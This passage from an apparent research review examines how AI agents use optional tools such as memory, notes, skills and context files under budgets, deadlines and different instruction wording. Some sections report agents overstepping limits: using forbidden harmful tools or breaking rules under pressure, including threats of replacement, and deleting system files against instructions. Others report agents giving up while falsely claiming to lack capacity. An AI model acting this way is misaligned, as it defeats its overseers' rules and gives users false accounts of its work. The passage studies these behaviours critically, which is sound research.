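The agent behaved in the opposite way when it lost its automatic screenshots. Normally, the harness returned a new screenshot of the window after each successful click or keystroke. When the researchers removed this feature and two related checks, the agent requested screenshots far more often. Over 26 tasks in GIMP, an image editor, it made 195 requests, up from 61. Over 23 tasks in a word processor, it made 196, up from 37, although that comparison is less reliable because the full agent's run used an earlier version of the harness. The agent completed one fewer task in each program, and neither loss was traced to a missing check. In GIMP, the extra requests helped raise the estimated cost by 57%.

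So this agent readily used an optional tool once it needed it, and had sensibly used it little before then. The contrast with the skills may depend on whether the agent can tell that something is missing. An agent that gets no new screenshot after a click obviously lacks information, while an agent that misreads a phrase has no reason to look it up. If this is right, supplying information automatically matters most when the agent would not notice that it was missing.

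### What the model can see without the memory

Supplying memory automatically does not guarantee that an agent benefits from it. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 108 household tasks in a simulator, such as drinking coffee from a mug and then washing it. The agent saw only the images from before and after its last action and a list of its past actions, each marked as a success or failure. On every turn, the prompt required it to write notes on what to remember, which the harness returned on the next turn. The notes were meant for situations such as when an agent sees a dirty plate, then turns away to fetch a sponge and can no longer see the plate.

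Removing the list had mixed effects. The stronger models seemed to do better with the list, but the paper is ambiguous about the weaker ones, and Tupini and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. The list may have been partly redundant, because on each turn the agent also wrote a plan for all the remaining steps, and the harness carried that plan forward. For example, a plan that still included a step to clean the plate would already show that the plate was dirty.

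The six studies differ both in who decides to store the information and in what the model can see without it:

| Study | Who decides to store information | What the model has without it | Scores with the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanal and colleagues | The agent | The conversation so far | Same or lower |
| Liu | The harness | A task of at most four steps | About the same |
| Wang and colleagues | The harness | No stored observations or progress | Higher |
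| Yu and colleagues | The harness | One screenshot or all of them, and no signals | Higher |
| Du and colleagues | The harness | No recovery notes from earlier tasks | Higher |
| Tupini and colleagues | The prompt requires a list every turn | Two images, past actions and the last plan | Mixed |

Whether the memory was optional does not explain these results well. The one memory that agents could decline to use performed worst, but two of the automatic or compulsory ones brought no clear benefit either. Overhead alone doesn't explain the results, because the memories that helped also added text to the model's input. Liu ran a control with prompts of matched length and concluded that extra length did not cause the lower scores. Overhead probably decides the outcome only when the notes contain little new information.

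The loss of earlier context fits the results better. Memory clearly helped when it held the model's only copy of some information, and did nothing or did harm when the model could still read the original. This also agrees with the 51.6-point gain that GPT-6 Astra got from saved material when each task began with a fresh conversation. An agent may therefore be right to write few notes while its whole history is still in the context, but this becomes neglect if the harness later cuts that history and the agent has saved nothing.

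The desktop agent that had every screenshot and still did worse fits the pattern least well, although the missing signals may explain its result. Selection may also explain part of the pattern. In all three studies where removing a component did harm, the researchers had built the system themselves. A team that finds its memory useless will usually leave it out of the final system, so ablations of finished systems should tend to show that each part helps.

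### The same component with other models and tasks

The effect of memory varies even when the harness retrieves from it automatically at every step, as it did in *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The study swapped an agent's memory and reasoning method and kept the rest of the agent fixed. Its main test was DeliveryBench, a simulated courier job scored by the agent's hourly profit. The scores here are averages over three runs with GPT-5 mini.

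An agent that alternated between reasoning and acting made a profit of 8.54 with a basic memory, which mainly returned raw observations and fragments of earlier steps. Its profit rose to 30.67 with MemoryBank, which returned more condensed guidance. The same change raised the profit of an agent that wrote a plan before acting from 6.18 to 26.78. A third agent, which used plain step-by-step reasoning, gained less, and better memory didn't consistently raise its profit.

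All of these agents had a memory, so the large gains came from how it was organized. If the researchers had only tested removing the basic memory, they might have concluded that memory hardly matters for this task. The results for free-form notes in *Beyond pass@1* therefore call for caution, since a better-organized memory might have done well on the same tasks. Task length also matters. Chen and colleagues found less consistent gains from memory in MiniGrid, a set of short grid puzzles, than in the long courier task.

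On planning, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on 139 questions that require searching the web, reading files and calculating. In the plain harness, the model planned as it went along. The second made it write a complete plan before it could use any tools. The third divided the work into planning, acting and rating the result. The last two did not let the agent skip planning, so a weak result from either cannot be explained by the agent failing to plan.

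On the harder questions, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, and the plain harness did worst. That figure excludes runs that a software fault spoiled. If they count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. On the easier questions, the gap for Opus was 3 points without the spoiled runs. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by 6 points on the harder questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's varied by 17. Gemini was most accurate and cheapest when it wrote the whole plan in advance.

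Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but on the harder questions the strongest Claude model gained the most from a structured one. The benefit seems to depend on the difficulty of the question as well as the strength of the model. Agents with structured harnesses made fewer tool calls but recovered more often from mistakes on the harder questions, so the plans appear to have changed what they did.

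Planning may not account for the full 28 points. Some of the difference may come from the tools, because the plain harness gave agents a web browser while the other two gave them a search tool. Starace also ran every model with its extended reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, the same models might do the thinking unprompted, and a compulsory plan would then help them less in ordinary use.

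## Experiments with budgets, deadlines and long tasks

Agents may skip notes and checks because they are short of steps or time, or they may skip them even when they have enough of both. To find out which, researchers have to vary the limits on steps or time while keeping the tasks and tools the same.

### How pressure could crowd out a check

When steps or tokens are limited, every optional call leaves fewer for the task. The checkpoint described earlier takes 1 step and rescues a run 80% of the time. If the agent has exactly enough steps left to finish a task worth 60 steps, making the checkpoint prevents it from finishing. Even if a mishap were certain, the checkpoint would save only 48 steps on average, so the agent is right to skip it. But if the mishap would harm the user as much as losing 10,000 steps, the checkpoint is worth making at any risk above 0.75%.

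A deadline has the same effect, but only if the agent knows roughly how much time has passed. A nearly full context should make notes more valuable, because the agent is about to lose whatever it hasn't written down. But a note also takes up remaining space, and the agent may decide to finish early instead. A reward for finishing, or a threat if it fails, makes completing the task matter more relative to the damage that a safety tool prevents.

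A limit can also reduce how often an agent uses a tool without changing any of its decisions. If an agent would have run its tests at step 40 but the harness stops it at step 30, the log contains no test run, even though the agent never chose to skip the tests.

### Limits on steps and tokens

Agents can leave most of a large tool budget unused. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web research agents separate budgets for searching and for opening pages. On BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 7.9 searches when allowed 10, 13.8 when allowed 30 and 14.2 when allowed 100. With the largest budget, it answered only 12.6% of the questions correctly.

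The researchers then added a tracker that showed the agent how many calls it had used and how many remained after every tool response. With an allowance of 10 calls, accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.8%, and the agent opened 1.09 pages per question instead of 0.60. With an allowance of 100, accuracy rose by 2 points. The tracker also came with advice on using the tools at different budget levels, so the gains may be due more to the advice than to the call counts.

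Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, used a placebo to separate such effects. Their harness gave the model a faulty program, tested each attempted repair, and reported how many hidden tests it passed. The main model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, tried 136 tasks four times in each condition:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No tight limit | 73.5% |
| Limit of about two attempts, not mentioned | 53.5% |
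| Same limit, with an irrelevant sentence added | 60.7% |
| Same limit, announced | 57.9% |

Announcing the limit improved results by 4.4 points, but a placebo sentence saying that the task was part of a batch did at least as well. A countdown on every turn did no better than a neutral message. The harness ran all the tests itself and offered no optional tools, so the experiment can't show whether a limit makes agents check less. But it does raise the possibility that some of the tracker's benefit came from adding any text. The two results could also differ because an agent can count its remaining searches but can't easily count tokens.

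A step limit affects some models more than others. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), agents wrote automatic checks for whether code met its specification. Two agents with open-weight models submitted their checks on 68% and 77% of tasks when limited to 30 steps, and on 95% when limited to 50. The submitted checks were no better at 50 steps than at 30, but they became more faithful to the specification when the limit rose from 50 to 80. The limit made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol.

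Another approach is to count checking against a fixed budget. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming contest in which tokens and local tests use up credits. Penalties for wrong submissions only break ties, and a local test uses credits that could go towards another problem, so submitting untested code may be a good strategy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attempted many problems and got more of them wrong, consistently beat the more cautious GPT-5-Codex. The credit charges were the same for both models, so this is evidence about their strategies and not about how the charge for a test affects how often agents run it.

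### Deadlines

A short deadline can end a run before the agent checks its work. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) gave three coding agents either 60 or 600 seconds to write tests for existing code. With the longer limit, the tests' average pass rate rose from 10.5% to 92.4% in Java and from 5.5% to 91.4% in Python. The paper attributes the low rates to agents running out of time to validate and repair their work, so we can't tell from this result whether they would have chosen to skip those steps.

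A deadline mentioned only once may put little pressure on an agent. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) studied agents that had to reach an agreement before time ran out. They often failed when they learned the time limit only at the start. The same model succeeded when the limit was a number of turns, or when every turn included a short message to act with urgency. That message worked better than a numerical countdown, even though it contained no information about the time left. Agents seem to be poor at tracking time or at working out what to do about it.

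The negotiating agents had no tests or notes to neglect, and we don't know whether the same urgent message would make a coding agent drop its tests. *Late but Valuable* (2026) describes other recent deadline studies as concerned with reasoning quality, response length or time limits. It also gives the example of a laboratory, where a late answer can ruin a sample, so checking could be the wrong choice.

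### A nearly full context

*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing how pressure affects the use of a bookkeeping tool. The tool lets the agent replace part of its history with its own summary and retrieve the original later. The experiments used 90 document research questions and 22 machine learning competitions, with context sizes from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The agent could see how full the context was, was told to consider summarizing only at 85%, and got a warning near the limit. If a request was still too long, the harness removed the oldest events.

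GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro used the tool in 42% to 53% of tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 used it in 4%. These figures combine all the context sizes, so they don't show whether the models used the tool more often when the context was smaller. They also include tasks that never came close to filling the context, where skipping the tool was correct.

With a 64,000-token context, Opus 5.5 usually responded to the first warning by giving its answer and stopping, while the other three models mostly wrote a summary and carried on. Stopping can be sensible if the agent already has the answer, but at small context sizes Opus 5.5 scored lower with this tool than when the harness summarized automatically. GPT-6.1 Sol did much better with the tool, scoring 56% on the document questions with a 32,000-token context, compared with 21% when the harness did the summarizing. It also went back to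 the archived originals after 19% of its summaries.

When the researchers removed the instruction to wait until 85%, Opus 5.5 summarized regularly, so its low uptake does not reflect a general reluctance to use the tool. With a context of 128,000 tokens, it typically started when only 16% was full. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also started much earlier, and with contexts of that size or larger they scored about 8 points lower than with automatic summarizing. Using the tool more lowered scores here because the agents were compressing information they still had room to keep.

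Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work early as it approached its perceived context limit. Summarizing the history was not enough to fix this, so Anthropic's harness cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a written handover. Opus 4.5 largely did not finish early, even without this reset. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* repeats the observation about Sonnet 4.5, but neither account reports how many notes or tests the agent skipped.

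In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured a related behavior in Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which have a known solution length and fitted easily within the models' limits. The model gave up and claimed that it lacked the capacity to continue in 73.4% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66.3% for DeepSeek R1, but only 10.7% for Sonnet 4.5. So the older models often acted as if they were near their limits when they were not. The researchers think this happens because models overestimate how many tokens they need. But the researchers asked for the estimate after the attempt, so the model may have guessed high because it had just given up. The puzzles also involved no optional tools.

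### Rewards and threats

In *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), an agent can attempt its task with a safe tool or a harmful one that its instructions forbid. The safe tool always returns an error. The agent then receives up to 12 increasingly forceful messages about, for example, a deadline, financial losses or plans to replace it. The 12 models tested used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of scenarios before any such message and 46.9% by the end.

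Some of this increase could occur even if the messages had no effect. The figure without pressure covers one round of up to 12 turns, while the figure with pressure covers up to 13 rounds, and a single forbidden call in any of them counts. GPT-4o used the forbidden tool in 4.7% of scenarios in the first round. If every round had the same independent chance, the total would be

1 − 0.953¹³ = 46.5%

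which is almost exactly the 46.1% that Sehwag and colleagues observed. This doesn't prove that the messages had no effect on GPT-4o, since over 90% of its forbidden calls came immediately after one. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation predicts 39%, but the actual figure was 77.8%. Something beyond the extra chances changed that model's behavior, either the messages or the repeated errors from the safe tool.

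This experiment also differs from the usual neglect of a safety tool because the safe tool could never succeed, whereas a backup or test normally works and takes an extra step. It measures whether an agent would break a rule rather than fail.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) makes a similar comparison using travel planning, web and other tasks. Under high pressure, the rules conflicted with the user's goal. In one task, the agent had to get the user to Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying, but the fastest train would arrive five hours after that. The agent decided to book a flight as an exception, but it refused to do so when the urgent wording was removed.

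GPT-4o's average compliance with the rules fell from 0.711 under low pressure to 0.545 under high pressure, while its success rate rose from 0.609 to 0.690. Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance fell further, from 0.692 to 0.468, and its success rate also fell. The success rate includes tasks that the agent completed by breaking a rule, so GPT-4o's higher rate is not evidence that it did better work.

Jiang and Tang attribute the drop in compliance to the agent's perception of pressure. To test this, they separated the planning model from the urgent messages and errors. This removed almost half of the drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only about an eighth for GPT-4o, whose compliance still fell by 0.146. Most of GPT-4o's drop therefore seems to have another cause, perhaps the conflict between the rules and the goal.

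### Forgetting a rule or choosing to break it

On longer tasks, an agent has more work it could lose and more time to forget its instructions. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gradually lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They collected over 3,100 runs from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. Success rates usually held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few additions to the task on websites, and later in operating systems and databases.

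A language model sorted the failures into seven types, two of which are easy to confuse. In "memory limitation", the information is no longer in the context, for example because the harness removed it. In "catastrophic forgetting", the instruction is still in the context but the agent doesn't act on it. For example, an agent might delete a system file after being told early on to leave such files alone. A note file could prevent the first type, but it would do little for the second unless the agent reread the note at the right moment.

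Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. However, their main breakdown of failures is by setting rather than length, so it does not show this shift directly. The label "forgetting" also implies that the agent overlooked the instruction, but the log could show the same actions if the agent remembered the instruction and decided to ignore it.

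Repeating a rule can help show whether an agent forgot it or chose to break it, since a reminder should help only if the agent forgot. Jiang and Tang tested prompts that stated the rules prominently and repeatedly. Under high pressure, compliance with these prompts rose from 0.328 to 0.409 for Qwen3-32B but fell from 0.545 to 0.511 for GPT-4o. This fits their view that smaller models tend to forget rules while more capable ones reason their way around them. The models in PropensityBench also knew the rule, since they answered over 99% of the time, when asked, that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool. The best test would repeat the rule immediately before the agent acts, because an agent can still forget a rule repeated in its opening instructions 50 steps later.

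### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how often agents use a to-do list, note file or checkpoint when only the pressure changes. Agents searched little even when the limit was generous, which suggests that they can neglect tools without pressure, but we don't know how much pressure adds to the neglect.

The missing experiment would give agents the same tasks and tools and vary only the budget. Because models differ in how many steps they need, each model's budget should be a multiple of the median number it normally uses, such as 1, 1.5 or 3 times. Agents should be told the limit in some runs and given an irrelevant sentence instead in others, as in the experiment by Nabi and colleagues.

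The experiment should also count tool use only at moments when the researchers know the tool is needed. They could show the agent a number that it will need after the harness has cut it from the context, or require a command that sometimes corrupts the agent's work. Similar moments where the number stays visible or the command is harmless would show whether the agent can tell when it needs the tool. The harness could copy a run just before such a moment and continue each copy with a different stated budget, so that the researchers don't count a run that ended early as a choice to skip the tool.

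If pressure causes neglect, then as the stated budget shrinks, agents should become less likely to use a tool when it is needed, even with enough steps left for both the tool and the task. If they ignored the tool out of habit, they would rarely use it at any budget. An agent that was saving steps sensibly would drop unnecessary calls first and keep the necessary ones for as long as it had enough steps for them. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in use from 50% to 40%, an experiment would need about 385 independent moments at each budget when the tool is needed, which is fewer than the 544 runs that Nabi and colleagues used for each of their main conditions.

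## How instructions and tool descriptions change use

Agents leave useful tools unused even when they have plenty of steps left, so pressure can't be the whole explanation. If agents also neglect tools because the harness presents them badly, better wording alone should increase their use. In experiments, changes in wording have had very large effects on use, in one case raising it from zero to 80%, but their effect on results has been less reliable.

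### Vercel's test of its own documentation

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes a January 2026 test of ways to get coding agents to read the documentation for Next.js, the company's framework for building websites. Vercel tested its own documentation, on tasks it wrote and revised itself. The tasks focused on functions that were new in Next.js 16 and absent from the models' training data, so an agent relying on that data would often get them wrong.

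Vercel compared four conditions. In the first, the agent had no documentation. In the second, it could load the documentation as a skill. The third kept the skill and added an instruction to explore the project and then load the skill before writing any code. The instruction was in AGENTS.md, a file in the project folder that the harness puts in the agent's context on every turn. In the fourth, there was no skill, and AGENTS.md contained an index of the documentation.

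| Condition | Loaded the skill | Passed overall | Built | Passed style checks | Passed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | – | 53% | 84% | 95% | 63% |
| Skill | 44% | 53% | 84% | 89% | 58% |
| Skill and instruction | Over 95% | 79% | 95% | 100% | 84% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | – | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vercel thinks the index did best because the agent no longer had to decide whether to look something up. But the index only lists where each file is, so the agent still had to open the right one. Seeing a list of specific topics may have helped the agent more, whereas a skill's description has to cover the whole framework in a line or two. The index also came with an instruction to rely on the documentation rather than on training. Vercel did not try that instruction with the skill, so the instruction could account for some of the last 21 points. Vercel cut the index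 from 40 KB to 8 KB without lowering the pass rate.

The wording of the instruction to load the skill also affected performance. Agents told "You MUST invoke the skill" did worse than agents told to explore the project first. In one task, using a new caching feature required changes to both a page and the project's configuration file. The agent that started by loading the skill wrote the page correctly but didn't change the configuration file, while the agent that started by exploring the project changed both.

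According to Vercel, an agent that starts with the documentation copies its patterns before learning how the project is set up, whereas an agent that has already explored the project can use the documentation to fill in what it is missing. This is plausible, but Vercel describes only one such task and gives no pass rate for the stronger wording. The better instruction also added a request to explore the project, so its advantage may have little to do with its milder tone.

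Wix also tested its own material, and *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals* reports a similar problem. Agents followed skills closely and were less likely to look for a simpler approach. One skill specified a library that did not match the project, so the agent built a component with it, discovered the mismatch and started again. That agent used 94% more tokens than one with improved documentation. When building extensions, agents completed 78% of tasks with skills and 85% with the improved documentation, although they judged their own success. An instruction to load a skill first can therefore backfire if the skill contains a mistake.

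### Why 44% uptake gained nothing

The instruction raised Vercel's pass rate by 26 points at an uptake of about 95%, so loading the skill appears to add 26 / 0.95, or about 27 points. By the dilution formula, an uptake of 44% should then have added

0.44 × 27 ≈ 12 points

but the pass rate did not change at all.

Chance is one possible explanation for the missing 12 points. Vercel's pass rates could all have come from as few as 19 tasks. With 19 tasks, the missing points amount to only about two tasks, and the instruction's whole gain to five. Suppose that those five tasks needed the skill and that the agent had an independent 44% chance of loading it in each. The probability that it loaded the skill in none of them would be 0.56⁵, or 5.5%, which is low but not low enough to rule out chance. Vercel repeated runs to reduce the effect of chance but does not report how much the results varied.

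The uptake figure may also come from a different set of runs, because 56% of 19 is not a whole number. Vercel may have counted loading over repeated runs or in an earlier version of the test. If it used an earlier version, the 44% and the 53% come from different tests and cannot be used together.

Another possibility is that the agent loaded the skill in the wrong cases. It most needs the documentation when a function has changed since its training, but it may have no information about the change that would prompt it to check. It might then load the skill mainly for tasks it could have done without it. Vercel does not report which tasks the agent loaded the skill for, so we cannot test this from its report.

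Vercel suspects that an unused skill can distract the agent, because the pass rates for tests and style checks both fell slightly. Each fall amounts to one task out of 19. For distraction to cancel a 12-point gain, the 56% of runs that did not load the skill would have to lose an average of about 21 points. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against such a large effect. The researchers made 83 skills available to agents that searched blockchain programs for 120 known security flaws. Three of the seven combinations of model and harness never loaded a skill, and with the skills available these agents found 2 more flaws, 2 fewer and 3 fewer than without them. If 83 unused descriptions had so little effect, one is unlikely to have lowered the pass rate of Vercel's agents by 21 points.

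The estimate of 27 points is also probably too high, because the instruction told the agent to explore the project as well as load the skill. If exploring alone accounted for 10 of the 26 points, loading the skill added about 17, and an uptake of 44% should have added about 7 points, or one or two tasks. A smaller benefit and a small test are enough to explain the result, even if the unused skill did no harm.

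### Names and descriptions

An agent chooses a skill from its name and description, so improving the text inside the skill won't make agents choose it more often. *Skilldex* (2026) notes that Anthropic's guide to creating skills lists skills failing to load as a known problem, and attributes this mainly to descriptions that are too short, too generic or badly worded.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* that a skill's description can strongly affect whether an agent uses it. They used a skill that asks the agent to check its work before claiming to have finished. Its description recommends it to an agent "about to claim work is complete, fixed, or passing", and mentions code commits. An agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never loaded the skill in 75 simulated customer-service tasks. After an automatic optimizer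 rewrote the skill's description and body, the agent loaded it in 60 of 75. The agent could not see the body before deciding whether to load the skill.

Higher uptake does not mean a description suits the task. On 120 business tasks, the agent loaded the original skill 21 times, the version rewritten for customer service 79 times, and the version written for those business tasks 67 times. These counts come from single runs and can vary a lot. For example, the agent loaded another skill with exactly the same description as the original in 37 tasks.

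The original skill was worth loading on the business tasks. The agent completed 45.0% of them when the researchers kept the skill's full text in the context, compared with 36.4% without the skill, and read about 14% more input. When the agent could choose whether to load the skill, it did so in fewer than a fifth of tasks. This is fairly strong evidence of neglect, although the researchers tested loading on a later release of the model. On customer service, where the agent never loaded the skill, having it in the context made a difference of only 2.7 points.

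Agents can overlook even a clearly described skill when many others are installed. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 82 tasks, keeping the relevant skills installed and varying the number of irrelevant ones. Agents loaded 73.6% of the relevant skills when there were no irrelevant ones, but 27.4% when there were 1,000. In about half of those latter runs, they loaded nothing. Agents seldom picked a wrong skill instead.

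When the researchers asked the same models only to choose skills from the same long list, without starting the task, the models picked 73.9% of the relevant ones, so the descriptions were good enough for the models to recognize the right skills. The researchers argue that each description works like a small conditional instruction to load a skill if a certain situation arises, and that following a thousand of these competes with doing the task.

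In ten of the tasks, replacing the details of the irrelevant skills with placeholders of about the same length raised the share of relevant skills that agents loaded from 18.6% to 63.9%, so the length of the list was not the main problem. Telling agents to plan their use of skills before starting raised the share only to 44.6%. In one run, the agent wrote that it would load three skills and then loaded one.

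Having a model choose up to five skills before the agent started worked better. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, this raised the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts from 38.6% to 51.6%, which matched the share with no irrelevant skills. Few projects have libraries this large, and with ten irrelevant skills, agents still loaded about 68% of the relevant ones.

### The same wording with different models

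A description that one model always acts on may have no effect on another. In the security audits, Gao and colleagues did not instruct agents to use the skills. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, loaded at least one skill in each of its 40 audits, while Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, loaded none in 40. DeepSeek V4 Pro also loaded none when it ran in Codex, so the harness alone doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 loaded them. With the skills, GPT-5.5 found 97 of the 120 flaws, up from 79 without them. Opus 4.8 may have missed a similar benefit, but Gao and colleagues did not test this by making it load the skills.

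Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, did compare a free choice with an instruction to load every skill. The skills were written for the 84 tasks and came close to spelling out the solutions:

| Model | No skills | Free to choose | Told to load all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.8% | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20.5% | 31.6% | 41.2% |

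When free to choose, Opus 4.6 loaded all the relevant skills in 49% of runs, yet it got almost four-fifths of the benefit. It may have skipped skills mostly where they mattered least, or one skill may often have been enough. Vercel's agents had a similar uptake rate and gained nothing, so the rate alone is a poor guide to how much benefit an agent is missing. Kimi K2.5 already loaded at least one skill in 86% of runs and had nothing to gain from the instruction.

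An instruction to load everything is only safe when the skills are known to fit the tasks. When agents had to search a large public collection that contained no skills written for these tasks, Kimi scored 2.0 points lower than it did with no skills, and Qwen3.5 scored 0.8 points lower. These differences are small, but even when an unsuitable skill doesn't lower the score, the agent uses tokens to read it.

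An agent may also load a skill and then fail to use it well. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of runs with skills.

### Worked examples and the "think" tool

An agent can learn from a description that a tool exists without learning how to use it well. Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (March 2025) tested whether worked examples help. The tool was a scratchpad that only recorded thoughts. Its description said to use it for complex reasoning or as a kind of memory. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and handled simulated customer requests in τ-bench, a test where it must follow a company's rules.

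In the airline part of the test, the agent completed 33.2% of tasks without the tool, 40.4% with it, and 58.4% with both the tool and instructions on how to use it. The instructions told the agent to stop after each tool result, list the rules that applied, and check that it had all the information it needed and that the rules allowed its planned action. They also included worked examples of cancelling a flight and of booking three tickets with checked bags.

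These figures come from the article's table. Its text gives 57.0% with the tool and examples and 37.0% without either, and does not explain why these differ from the table. The gain is large in both versions, and the table indicates that most of it came from the instructions. The chance of completing the same task five times in a row stayed at 10.0% with the tool alone and rose to 34.0% with the tool and instructions.

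Anthropic does not report how often the agent called the tool, so the instructions may have made it call the tool more often, improved its thinking in each call, or both. The instructions may also have helped independently of the tool. The booking example works through the baggage allowance for each type of member, which would help an agent wherever it did its reasoning. Anthropic did not test the examples without the tool.

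On the retail tasks, which have simpler rules, the agent completed 81.2% with the tool and no examples, compared with 78.3% without the tool. Agents may need less explanation of a tool when the task is easier. Anthropic also found that long or complex guidance worked better in the agent's standing instructions than in the tool's description, though it gives no figures.

The results are now mostly of historical interest. In December 2025, Anthropic added a note recommending extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it responds, over a separate tool in most cases. In the original test, extended thinking did about as well on the airline tasks as the tool without examples, so the recommendation reflects later improvements in the models. It is also consistent with the scratchpad experiment described earlier, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly wrote down what it would have written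 anyway.

### What permanent instructions cost

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of file more broadly than Vercel did, with four coding agents and 438 programming tasks. For 138 of the tasks, the project's developers had written a file themselves. The researchers also had the agents generate files for all the projects.

Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average. Generated files lowered it by 2 points on the same tasks and by 0.5 points on the other 300. All three changes could be due to chance. Cost clearly rose, by 20% to 23% with generated files and by up to 19% with developer-written ones.

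The agents mostly did what the files asked. They searched more and read more files. They used uv, a program that manages Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. That comparison overstates the instruction's effect, because a project whose file mentions uv probably needs it. But agents also ran more tests with the files than without them on the same tasks, so agents ignoring the files can't explain the lack of improvement.

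A more likely reason is that the files contained little the agents could not find by looking. Many included an overview of the project, but agents with an overview took about as long to reach the relevant code as agents without one. GPT-5.1 Mini even searched for the file and reread it, although its contents were already in context. Vercel's index was different because it led to facts about new functions that were not in the model's training data. This matches the memory experiments, in which memory helped most when it held information the agent could not otherwise see.

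The evidence on context files is mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) mentions another study in which the files saved time and tokens. But the review *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists both Khatri's experiment and the one by Gloaguen and colleagues as null or conflicting results.

The length of an instruction is usually a small part of its cost. Zhou and colleagues model an agent that rereads everything on each turn. If the fixed instructions and tool definitions take *F* tokens and the conversation grows by *h* tokens per turn, a run of *R* turns reads

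*R* × *F* + *h* × *R*(*R* − 1)/2 tokens

A run of 40 turns with *F* = 10,000 and *h* = 1,000 reads 1.18 million tokens. A 400-token instruction that doesn't change the agent's behavior adds 16,000 tokens, or 1.4%. If the instruction makes the agent take four more turns, the run reads about 17% more tokens. In the researchers' data, the rules that optimizers added to skills raised input by about 16% and success by only 0.1 points.

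A permanent instruction makes more sense for memory. Anthropic's memory tool comes with an instruction to check the stored notes before doing anything else, which uses about one call when there are no notes. An agent that has just lost its context can't tell what is missing, so without the instruction it might never look. However, Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that every preloaded instruction uses up some of the model's attention. It recommends skills for guidance that agents rarely need, but this works only if the agent can tell when it needs the guidance.

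The benefit of the memory instruction itself is unknown. Anthropic reports that a memory folder raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on a set of research questions from 60.4% to 67.2%, but this compares having a folder with having none, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. An agent can also follow an instruction to keep notes but write poor ones. After 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had filled 31 files, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten files, including lessons from its failures, and had won three gym badges. Opus 4.6 is a stronger model, so better notes may explain only part of its progress.

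### A planned test of wording

These experiments each changed a few words on a few tasks, and often changed something else at the same time. In *Skill Roulette* (November 2026), Lee, Lulla and colleagues plan to vary the wording systematically in 20,400 trials. The paper is a registered report, which sets out the methods before the data are collected, so it has no results yet.

The trials will combine four harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi) with two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent will normally get one short programming task on a small web server, one skill that clearly matches it and three that don't. Before the main trials, Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code must load the right skill in all 60 attempts for each kind of task. If it loaded the right skill only 95% of the time, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing (0.95⁶⁰), so later failures should not be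 due to a poor match between skill and task.

Eight of the nine hypotheses concern whether the agent loads the skill. They cover the detail in its name and description, near-duplicate skills, names that conflict with descriptions, the number of other skills, instructions that discourage skill use or contradict the task, instructions that encourage skill use, the phrasing of the task, and requests that combine several tasks. The ninth is whether having a skill available changes what the agent does, even if the agent never loads it. For instance, an agent might run the project's tests more often when a testing skill is listed. Testing this hypothesis could show whether unused skills have the kind of side effects Vercel suspected.

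To test encouragement, the researchers will compare no instruction with "Use skills where relevant", "You must use available skills" and an order to use a particular skill by name. They will start with a skill description that agents act on about half the time, so uptake can rise or fall. They will also give the same instructions when no suitable skill is present. If stronger wording raises uptake equally in both cases, it has made the agent more obedient but no better at judging when a skill is useful.

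Small improvements in uptake could matter a great deal in work that needs several skills. If an agent has to make four independent choices and gets each right 60% of the time, it gets all four right with probability

0.6⁴ ≈ 13%

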